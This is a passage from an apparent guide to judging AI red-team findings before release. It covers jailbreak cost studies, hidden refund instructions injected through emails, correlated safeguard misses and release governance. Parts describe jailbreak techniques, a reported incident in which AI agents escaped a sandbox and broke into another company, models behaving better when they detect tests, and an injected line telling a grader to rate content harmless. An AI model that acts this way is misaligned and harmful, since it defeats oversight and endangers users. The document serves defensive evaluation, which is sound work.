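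To test their forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these queries to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was roughly a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been badly wrong.

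The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. This is an advantage for a release review because an underestimate could lead a developer to think a dangerous system is safe.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

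The researchers also tried the method on failures that need no attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. A developer most needs a forecast when the small test has shown no problem. In those cases, the predicted probability was off by an average of 0.14, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 0.18.

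The results are promising but not strong enough for a reviewer to approve a release on a forecast alone. The fitted line depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The experiments used older models and queries written by software. The forecasts also rest on the assumption that queries after release will resemble those in the test, which would quickly become false if attackers adapted.

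A developer can still borrow the idea of asking each question many times. The invented grocer replayed each of its 3,000 questions once. If it asked the most worrying ones a few hundred times each, it might find that one of them gets a wrong answer 1 time in 50, which a single replay would usually miss.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

When a failure depends on an attacker, the effort an attack takes may be a better measure of likelihood than frequency. FAR.AI measured this effort in dollars in its July 2026 comparison of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, in *AI Security Leaderboard*).

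The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques included fictional framings, false claims of authority and encoded text. Software randomly combined them into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. The researchers first tried each attack on 8 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. If it worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72, where it had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

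| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert used the same techniques as the software but chose better combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The success rate of a weak automated attacker may therefore greatly understate what a skilled person could do.

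The $14,200 figure also comes from the rule of three. None of the attacks tried on the two strongest models was universal, so the expected rate of universal attacks is at most about 3 divided by the number tried. An attacker searching in the same way would therefore need, on average, at least a third as many attacks as the researchers tried to find a universal one. Timm and colleagues multiplied this minimum by the cost of testing each attack. The result is a lower limit for this kind of search, and a better method might be far cheaper.

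The cost estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. An attacker without it might spend more, and one who wants help with a single request might spend less, because they don't need a universal jailbreak. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. Still, $58 would deter almost nobody, and $14,200 would not deter a government or a large criminal group.

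The judge's errors also affected the count. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so an attack that always worked might score only 67% and not be counted.

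The errors can't be quite that uniform, because the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. They found none on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with such a high miss rate, this is weak evidence that those models are safe in biology. The human labels also included no successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so nobody could measure how often the judge would miss one. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the ranking, which seems reasonable when the gap is this large.

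Google DeepMind replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection, since Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant but didn't measure whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. However, differences in severity don't affect how easy the jailbreaks are to find.

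FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can already defend against with publicly described methods. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

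*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* explains that developers have no agreed way to judge or compare their protections against biological misuse, which is why a shared minimum is useful. A model that fails FAR.AI's standard is easy to attack, but one that passes may still be vulnerable because the standard leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's answers.

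### What stronger attackers found

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one for malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder.

AISI had similar success with GPT-5.6. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's safety report, as cited in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks testers reported.

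AISI's tests came before FAR.AI's, so OpenAI may already have blocked AISI's attacks when FAR.AI tried its own. The results are compatible, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's cheap search through familiar techniques, while AISI's skilled testers got past earlier versions of its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing after FAR.AI's comparison, also count GPT-5.6 Sol among the models with a known universal jailbreak.

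More computing power doesn't settle how likely a failure is in real use either, because an automated search covers only the kinds of attack that the software tries. This limit applies even to OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which the company says used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip.

Expert time is another way to measure effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI had jailbroken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Seven hours would put off a curious teenager but would hardly slow a group that planned to use the jailbreak for months or pass it on, because a reusable jailbreak has to be found only once.

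For a release review, "an expert needed seven hours" is more informative than "we found no jailbreak", provided the reviewers also record the expert's skill level and access.

### Making the test resemble real use

All these estimates depend on how closely the test resembles real use. For chance failures, real conversations are usually the best source of test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest taking them from past use or a small trial release, but warn that people's questions may change later.

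A new product has no past conversations of its own. The invented grocer could use conversations between customers and its human support staff, but people may write differently to a machine. They might type shorter questions, switch languages more freely or ask things they would be embarrassed to ask a person.

Replays also become less realistic as a conversation goes on. Suppose a customer asked whether a cake contained nuts, and the human assistant asked which cake she meant. If the AI assistant answers without asking, the customer's recorded reply no longer makes sense. Testers can replay the first question exactly, but for later turns they need a person or another model to play the customer.

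Real conversations are much less useful for estimating how likely attacks are to cause failures, because few contain attacks and attackers will invent new methods once the product is available. For the hypothetical refund failure, testers should start with emails that fraudsters have sent to other companies, then change them as a fraudster would when the first attempts fail.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as xAI has acknowledged, and more testing can't correct this. If a model is careful only when it suspects a test, 60,000 clean answers may show nothing about how it answers customers. The rule of three would then give a low upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would apply only to tests.

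Testers can remove obvious clues that a test is artificial, such as a sender called "attacker", an impossible order number or a shop with only one product, and then run the realistic and artificial versions side by side. If the system fails more often in the realistic version, the artificial version understated the risk. If the rates match, reviewers have some reassurance, but the model may have identified both versions as tests.

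A limited trial avoids much of this problem because the questions come from real customers. If the invented grocer let its assistant answer 2,000 allergen questions a day, it would have 60,000 answers after a month. If all of them were right, the limit would fall to one wrong answer a day. But a wrong answer could also hurt customers in the trial, so staff would have to check each allergen answer before the customer saw it.

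## Checking whether the released product would stop the failure

Red teams often attack a model without the filters and real tools that are in the product customers use. Other parts of the product stop some of the model's failures before they reach a customer. Testing the model alone also misses failures that arise only in the product.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report both problems from their work at Microsoft. They advise starting from what a system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records. A made-up symptom does no harm in a story, but in a patient's summary it may lead a doctor to treat the wrong illness.

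### Failures outside the model

In one of the Microsoft tests, a service that used AI to process videos was vulnerable because it ran an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker might have reached internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network; retraining the model would not have helped.

Companies face a similar question when they decide which AI bugs reported by outsiders are security flaws. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on the product's users. The flaw is "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. It is one level lower, "important", if the victim has to click something. Getting a service to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, doesn't count as a vulnerability.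 Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating.

Google's AI bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It excluded jailbreaks at launch, partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Google (2023) also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools. The maximum reward depends on the product. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for a flaw that leaks sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for one in its other products.

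Security teams use these rules to decide what to investigate or pay for, but the rules are a poor test of whether a product is safe to release. The wrong allergen answer in the invented grocer example could kill a customer, yet it would probably not count as a security flaw because nobody attacked anything.

### Comparing the test with the release

Before reviewers decide that the product would stop a failure, they should compare the system that failed with the one that customers will get.

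| Setting | What reviewers need to know |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model that answered in the test is the one in the release |
| System instructions | Whether both had the same standing instructions |
| Filters | Which filters ran, how strict they were, and whether they covered images and files as well as typed text |
| Tools and permissions | What the system could do in the test, and what it will be able to do after release |
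| Data | Which emails, documents and records the system reads, and who can write to them |
| Access | Who can use the product, and whether any users are exempt from the filters |
| Monitoring | Who or what looks for abuse, and how quickly someone can act |

A test can even run on the wrong model version without anyone noticing. Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 for part of an experiment in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. Testers should log which model version gave each answer.

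Filters often change between testing and release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. But the filters Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic warns that they might be easier to get past. It also lets some customers use its models without these filters after checking who they are, so a reviewer can't count on the filters to stop a failure when those customers use the model.

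The test environment can also be safer than the released product. OpenAI says it changes a model's protections as the model moves from research to employees and then to the public. In research it relies heavily on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) because it can't yet fully trust the model's behaviour. Employees then give the model wider access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage OpenAI depends more on the model's training, controls in the surrounding system and monitoring.

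OpenAI says it assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. Its internal advisory group may review that assessment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability.

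OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient, but repeating the assessment is sensible because a failure that only a sandbox contained during research may be uncontained once the model leaves the sandbox.

### Was the safeguard on during the test?

If a safeguard was on when the attack succeeded, the attack got past it, so reviewers can't count the safeguard as a reason the product is safe. If it was off, reviewers should switch it on, change nothing else and run the attack again.

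Reviewers also need to record what stopped each attempt. The refund attack on the hypothetical grocer works only 6% of the time, so most attempts fail even without a filter. If the attack failed in all 50 repeats with a filter on, by the rule of three its true success rate could still be about 6%, the same as without the filter. The evidence that the filter works is much stronger if the log shows that it blocked the email all 50 times.

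A reviewer who tests a safeguard against only one attack can be far too confident in it, because an attacker who is blocked will try another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old model. One automated attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguard, and on 3% when a second model screened the requests and answers. Another attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded on 19% against the same screening model, with about a thirtieth of the first attack's search effort.

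A safeguard can also perform well on ordinary requests and fail to stop attacks. One of the seven safeguards used the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It scored 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, but it blocked none of the attacks.

### Whether the safeguards fail together

Developers often use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if safeguard i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

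If both filters miss the same attacks, however, they still miss 10% together, and the second filter adds nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. For two safeguards that receive the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that gets past both:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each safeguard misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If p₁ and p₂ are both 10%, the formula reduces to P = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

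| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Attacks that get past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the number of attacks that get through.

Yang measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's live database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If the judges had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for known patterns without using an AI model. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently, so adding the rules to that judge caught more dangerous actions than adding the second judge.

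Improving one safeguard may not improve the product. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but a group of three judges was already catching all the additional actions it caught.

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites newer work on programs written by AI models, where a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the benefit it would have given if their failures were independent.

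Safeguards with nothing in common can still fail together, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this difference explained 71% of the association between the safeguards they tested, excluding the screening model. Choosing different designs is a reasonable start, but a developer still has to measure how often the safeguards fail together.

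Yang's encouraging figure for rules also comes from a fixed list of actions, and nobody was trying to evade the rules. The rules missed 52.9% on one part of the list, which covered subjects they were not written for. An attacker would look for actions that every safeguard misses, and a low overlap on a fixed list doesn't show how hard those are to find.

The most direct test is to attack the whole product with everything switched on. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that more attacks got through the combined safeguards than measurements of each safeguard separately had predicted, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate measurements. The models were old and the safeguards were unusually heavy, so the exact figures won't carry over to a current product.

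Reviewers can find some shared weaknesses by listing what each safeguard reads. Suppose the invented grocer has two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks in a test with typed messages. If both read only what the customer types, neither examines the forwarded email that contains the hidden refund instructions. A reviewer who multiplied the two rates would expect 1% of these attacks to get through, but the filters would stop none of them.

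Safeguards that refer doubtful cases to a person need the same scrutiny. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted referrals as catches or misses. A reviewer should count a referral as a catch only if someone will be available to answer it and the action is paused until they do.

### Putting the check in the refund tool

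Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output. A strong safeguard therefore works whatever the model writes.

The invented grocer could build such a safeguard into its refund tool. When the assistant requests a refund, the tool would search the grocer's own records for the required check and pay only if the check is there. Hidden text in an email might still cause the assistant to request the money, but the tool would not pay. Failure B would no longer occur in the product, even though the model would still have the weakness.

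A filter on the assistant's wording would not stop failure B. The assistant might write "Your refund is on its way", which is also what it should write after a legitimate refund, so the wording doesn't show that the assistant skipped the check.

The tool has to get its evidence from a source the assistant can't alter. If the assistant fills in a box marked "check completed", the hidden text can include an instruction to fill it in. The grocer should also look for other ways to pay out, such as store credit, that bypass the tool. The grocer can test the tool directly by sending it refund requests with no check on record. Since fixed code should give the same result every time, a few tests of each route would show more than hundreds of emails to the assistant.

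The hypothetical grocer should still keep a record of the model's weakness. If the grocer later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, hidden text might redirect a customer's groceries, and the check in the refund tool would not prevent it.

The other two invented failures need different safeguards. A wording filter might well catch the insulting rhyme, but it would pass a polite but false statement that a cake contains no peanuts. To stop the false statement, the product would have to check the answer against the ingredient records, or show the customer the records instead.

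### Noticing and undoing the harm

If nothing prevents a failure, the company may still be able to limit the damage. Anthropic uses slower, more powerful classifiers to search for jailbreaks afterward. These can do better than the filters that run during a conversation because no customer is waiting for them to finish, but by then the model has already given its answer.

Monitoring helps most when an attack takes longer than the response. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the record of the incident with its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can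 now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The replay is a useful test, but it is easier than a new incident because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

The invented grocer could use software that counts refunds and raises an alarm after the tenth suspicious one, and might then recover some of the money. Monitoring would help far less with the allergen failure, since a customer could eat the cake before anyone read the conversation.

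### How fast a fix can reach users

Anthropic's 2025 report says that adjusting its filters to block a newly found jailbreak often takes 1 to 10 days. A deeper flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. Users are exposed to the failure for longer than that, because the company has to notice it before starting on a fix.

A fraudster who sent the invented grocer 1,000 emails a day could take up to $3,000 a day, or $30,000 during a ten-day repair. The grocer could avoid most of that loss by switching off refunds while engineers worked. Reviewers should therefore ask how quickly someone can disable the affected feature, as well as how quickly engineers can repair it.

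How soon a fix protects users also depends on who has to install it. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday (CVE-2026-26129, CVE-2026-26164, CVE-2026-33111)* reports that Microsoft repaired three flaws in its Copilot assistant within the service itself, so customers did not have to install a new version. For two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI agents, Microsoft issued new versions of the software, according to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*. Each company that had built a product with the toolkit then had to update its own copy and would stay exposed until it did.

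Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The developer can later publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. An attacker can keep the old version indefinitely and run it without the developer's filters, access limits or monitoring. A company that uses such a model in its own product can fix that product, but the fix doesn't change other copies of the model.

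Before a model's weights are released, reviewers should therefore count only the safeguards built into the model, and test whether those survive further training meant to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied a combination of two such safeguards. The researchers removed dangerous material from the training data, then added circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful. Adding circuit breaking made the models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples of harmful answers, and to attacks on their internal activity. It improved their resistance to tampering with the weights only slightly, if at all.

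## Who reviews, and how far reviewers agree

Reviewing a failure takes several kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. The tester who found it knows how the attack went, including which variations didn't work, but may be too attached to the finding to judge how serious it is. A subject expert can tell whether the output would cause harm. An engineer who knows the product can tell what the system can access and which safeguards cover it. A decision-maker then weighs their findings and settles whether the release goes ahead.

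The person who makes the decision needs the authority to stop the launch and should not be responsible for the launch date. To review the wrong allergen answer, the invented grocer would need a food-safety specialist and an engineer who knows where the assistant gets its ingredient lists. The grocer's head of customer safety could then make the decision, rather than the manager who promised the launch date.

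### Who decides at the large developers

OpenAI divides the decision among its internal Safety Advisory Group, its leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the risk that remains after the safeguards and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject this advice, and the committee oversees the process.

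The leadership also answers for launch dates and revenue, so of the three bodies only the board committee has much independence from the launch. The committee had less at first, because its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The Decoder reported that OpenAI later made it an independent body under Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release until its safety concerns are met. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model and receives regular reports on newer models. It depends on those reports, so it can step in only if someone below it has described the problem accurately.

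Outsiders play a smaller role. OpenAI may ask independent experts to help the advisory group judge a proposed release. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for the European Union.

It also matters who writes the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Specialists placed with a product team learn more about the product, but they work beside the people waiting to launch it. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that month, which may change who decides.

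Other developers have also kept the decision inside the company. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave it to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft's 2025 framework gave it to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave it to internal governance councils. Policies like these show who has the authority to stop a release, but not that anyone would use it against a launch the rest of the company wanted.

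### Trained reviewers give different scores

The jailbreak scales are modelled on CVSS, a scale for software flaws that security teams were using long before anyone rated jailbreaks. Agreement among CVSS raters has been poor. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and most said the descriptions were clear.

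Participants disagreed most about scope, which is whether a flaw in one component can damage others. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing ten coins. For each of five common flaws, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other.

Participants also had to say whether a victim must do something before the attack works. One flaw let an attacker plant code in a web page, where it would run for anyone who visited. Of the participants who rated it, 58% said victims had to act and 42% said they didn't. The majority was right, because the official guidance counts the visit as an action, but evidently many people who score flaws professionally didn't know that.

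Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Sixty-eight percent of them gave at least one repeated flaw a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed, 27 up and 24 down, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

The study probably makes CVSS look somewhat worse than it is, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had told them cause arguments, and because a tiny change in the score can move a flaw from medium (up to 6.9) to high (from 7.0). Most participants still found CVSS useful, and one liked its questions but disliked the scoring. But a company that blocks a release for high-severity failures and not for medium ones could reach opposite decisions about the same failure, depending on who rated it and in which month.

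### Raters and AI answers

How much people agree about an AI system's answer depends on what they have to decide. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the two people who checked for planted instructions never disagreed, because they only had to see whether the system had done a specific thing.

Whether an answer is safe is a much more open question. In DICES, a dataset that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2023, more than 100 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers kept every rating, along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, instead of reducing each conversation to a single label. They think safety depends partly on culture and social setting, so some disagreement reflects real differences between people rather than carelessness. This reasoning still holds, although the chatbots of that period are obsolete.

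Suppose nine readers find a joke harmless and the tenth, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it threatening. Under a majority vote, the joke counts as safe. Recording the disagreement lets reviewers ask the tenth reader what the others missed, and whether many of the product's users would read the joke the same way.

If two reviewers at the invented grocer disagree about whether a cake contains peanuts, one of them is wrong, and they should settle it by checking the ingredient list. Reviewers need to know whether they disagree about a fact, a value or the meaning of the scale. More evidence settles disputes about facts, and clearer wording settles disputes about the scale. If reviewers still differ because they weigh a harm differently, the decision-maker should see both ratings and the reasons for them, since an average would hide the disagreement.

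### What brings ratings closer together

In Wunder and colleagues' study, neither years of experience with CVSS nor attending an official training course made a measurable difference to how often people gave the official answer. People who consulted the written guidance while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The best predictor of giving the official answer was knowing what the guidance said about awkward cases.

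Careful people may be more likely both to read the guidance and to score well, so this doesn't prove that reading it improves scores. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. But written criteria take little effort to write, and reviewers who all follow the same ones will at least disagree less about what the words mean.

Criteria are easier to apply when they come with examples. CVSS spreads its guidance over three documents, which Wunder and colleagues suspect is one reason people don't open them. A company could keep a single page of failures it has already rated, with the reasons for each rating. The hypothetical grocer could start with its ratings of the rhyme, the refund and the allergen answer.

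Matching the reviewer to the harm should also help. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact, for example because they didn't know what data the software held, but only three times that they lacked the context to judge whether the victim had to act. An engineer who knows the product can supply much of the missing context. An earlier study cited by Wunder and colleagues found that computer science students scored flaws less accurately than security students and professionals, although scores within those two groups also varied widely.

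Reviewers should write down their ratings before discussing them. This stops the first or most senior speaker from deciding the result and shows how much the reviewers initially disagreed, though it doesn't make their initial ratings agree more.

The way a tester describes a failure can sway reviewers too. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the software company's AI system for sorting reports of security flaws. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions adopted the reporter's language without checking the claims. Elastic added a second AI reviewer, which assesses the original report before seeing the first analysis. In testing, it caught errors in roughly 15% of cases, including severity scores that echoed the reporter's. Elastic considers the reporter's framing the largest source of wrong decisions among people as well. A human reviewer could likewise read the transcript before the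 tester's summary.

### More findings than people can check

Automated attacks can produce flags faster than people can read them, and conventional security teams already have the same problem. Elastic pays outsiders who report flaws in its products through the platform HackerOne. In the first half of 2026, Elastic received more than 1,390 reports, many of them generated by AI. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report, so checking them all by hand would have taken about 700 to 1,400 hours.

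At the same pace, one person at the invented grocer would need 157 to 313 hours, or about four to eight weeks, to investigate all 313 flags. If a quick reading removed the false alarms first, investigating the remaining 85 real failures would take one to two weeks.

Too many reports can also lead a team to work on the wrong thing. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, describes a change to OpenSC, a software library for smart cards. One observer thought the library's maintainers had replaced some code mainly because automated tools kept flagging it, and not because the replacement made the library much safer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 to reduce the number of poor ones.

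SRLabs advises teams to require evidence before assigning anyone to work on a finding. The evidence can be a short set of steps that reproduces the fault, a failing test, or an argument for how an outsider could reach the weak point. SRLabs also recommends merging duplicates and limiting how many findings a tool may submit at once.

These rules need to be applied carefully when testing an AI system. Requiring reliable reproduction would exclude the invented grocer's allergen failure, because it never recurred. Limiting submissions is safe only if the tool saves the findings it withholds, because the most dangerous one may be among them.

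### What a machine can sort

Elastic's system goes further and investigates the reports itself. An AI model works through eight stages, which include checking whether the claimed flaw is a real security problem, who could realistically exploit it and how severe it is. If the flaw looks plausible, the system can build a temporary copy of the product and try the attack. An engineer makes the final decision. Sorting a typical report costs about $2.

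The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 old reports whose outcomes were known. This result is useful, but high agreement is easier to reach when most reports are worthless. The system rejects about 70% of reports without trying to reproduce them. If the engineers had also rejected 70% of the 764 reports, software that rejected every report would have agreed with them 70% of the time without finding any flaws.

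In a sample of 300 reports, after five rounds of adjustment, engineers had accepted 68% of those the system would have accepted, so nearly a third of its acceptances were wrong by their standard. Rejecting a real flaw is the more dangerous mistake at a release gate, but Elastic gives no overall figure for how often the system would have done so.

Elastic also tuned its rules on its whole archive of more than 3,300 reports. If that included the 764 reports, the agreement figure may be too high. The company has used the system on new reports for several weeks but hasn't yet published its accuracy on them.

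None of this shows how well a machine would sort failures of AI systems. Elastic's engineers can often settle a dispute by running the attack on a fresh copy of the software. That is harder with an AI system, which may fail only once in 50 tries. Elastic's reports all concern security flaws, and many of the rules that made its sorting system accurate describe how the company's products are meant to behave. A system that sorts security reports equally well might immediately close the report of the invented grocer's allergen failure, because no attacker gained anything.

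Red-team transcripts are also especially risky for an AI model to read, because they are full of text written to manipulate AI models. An attack containing the words "rate this conversation as harmless" might mislead the model that sorts the transcripts as well as the target. Elastic worries about the same trick in the reports it receives. Its main defence is that the AI can't act on its conclusions. The AI writes them to a store, and a person reads them before anyone replies to the reporter or opens a repair request.

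### What to delegate and what to sample

Software is best suited to work that a person can check quickly. It can rerun an attack 50 times, search payment records, group flags that seem to share a cause, and pull out the relevant lines of a transcript. It can also sort the flags so that people read the most worrying ones first. SRLabs would leave decisions about severity and impact to people, because these decisions depend on knowing the system.

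If software closes flags by itself, reviewers need to read a random sample of what it closed. Suppose a program closed 200 of the invented grocer's 313 flags as false alarms, and a reviewer read 60 of them, chosen at random. If nine of the 200 were real failures, the reviewer would have about a 96% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one was a real failure, the chance of reading it would be 30%.

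Sampling tests the program well but can easily miss a single disastrous failure, so a person should still read every flag about a severe harm, even one the program has closed.

The sample should cover each type of failure separately. Elastic's test on 300 reports missed weaknesses that it found when it tested the system on the full archive. The system accepted too many reports of one type of flaw, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input, and rejected too many of another, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. A single accuracy figure for all of a company's flags could hide similar differences between types of failure.

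### Pressure and fatigue

A reviewer who wants a particular result can usually find a way to reach it. One participant in the CVSS study admitted to picking a setting arbitrarily to lower the total to a level that seemed right. A reviewer whose colleagues are waiting to release a product has a stronger motive to do this than that participant, who had no product release at stake, and each score on a jailbreak scale is another opportunity to adjust the result.

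There is little evidence on how well it works to give the decision to someone outside the launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its announcement doesn't prove that independent input was the reason. An easier precaution is to have reviewers record each score, with a reason, before anyone adds up the scores. A determined reviewer could still skew the result, but a colleague could challenge the recorded reasons.

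Honest reviewers get tired too. Before their main study, Wunder and colleagues asked 18 experienced users to score ten flaws, at about four minutes per flaw. Several said they felt depleted afterwards, so the researchers gave later participants only four flaws. They didn't test whether shorter sessions made the scores more accurate.

At two minutes each, a reviewer would read 20 of the invented grocer's flags in the 40 minutes that tired those experts. A company can measure how much fatigue affects its own reviewers by showing them a few answers twice, once early in a session and once late, and counting how often their ratings change. If the late ratings are more lenient, the sessions are too long.

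### When a known fault starts to look normal

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and NASA and the boosters' manufacturer had concluded that the damage was an acceptable risk.

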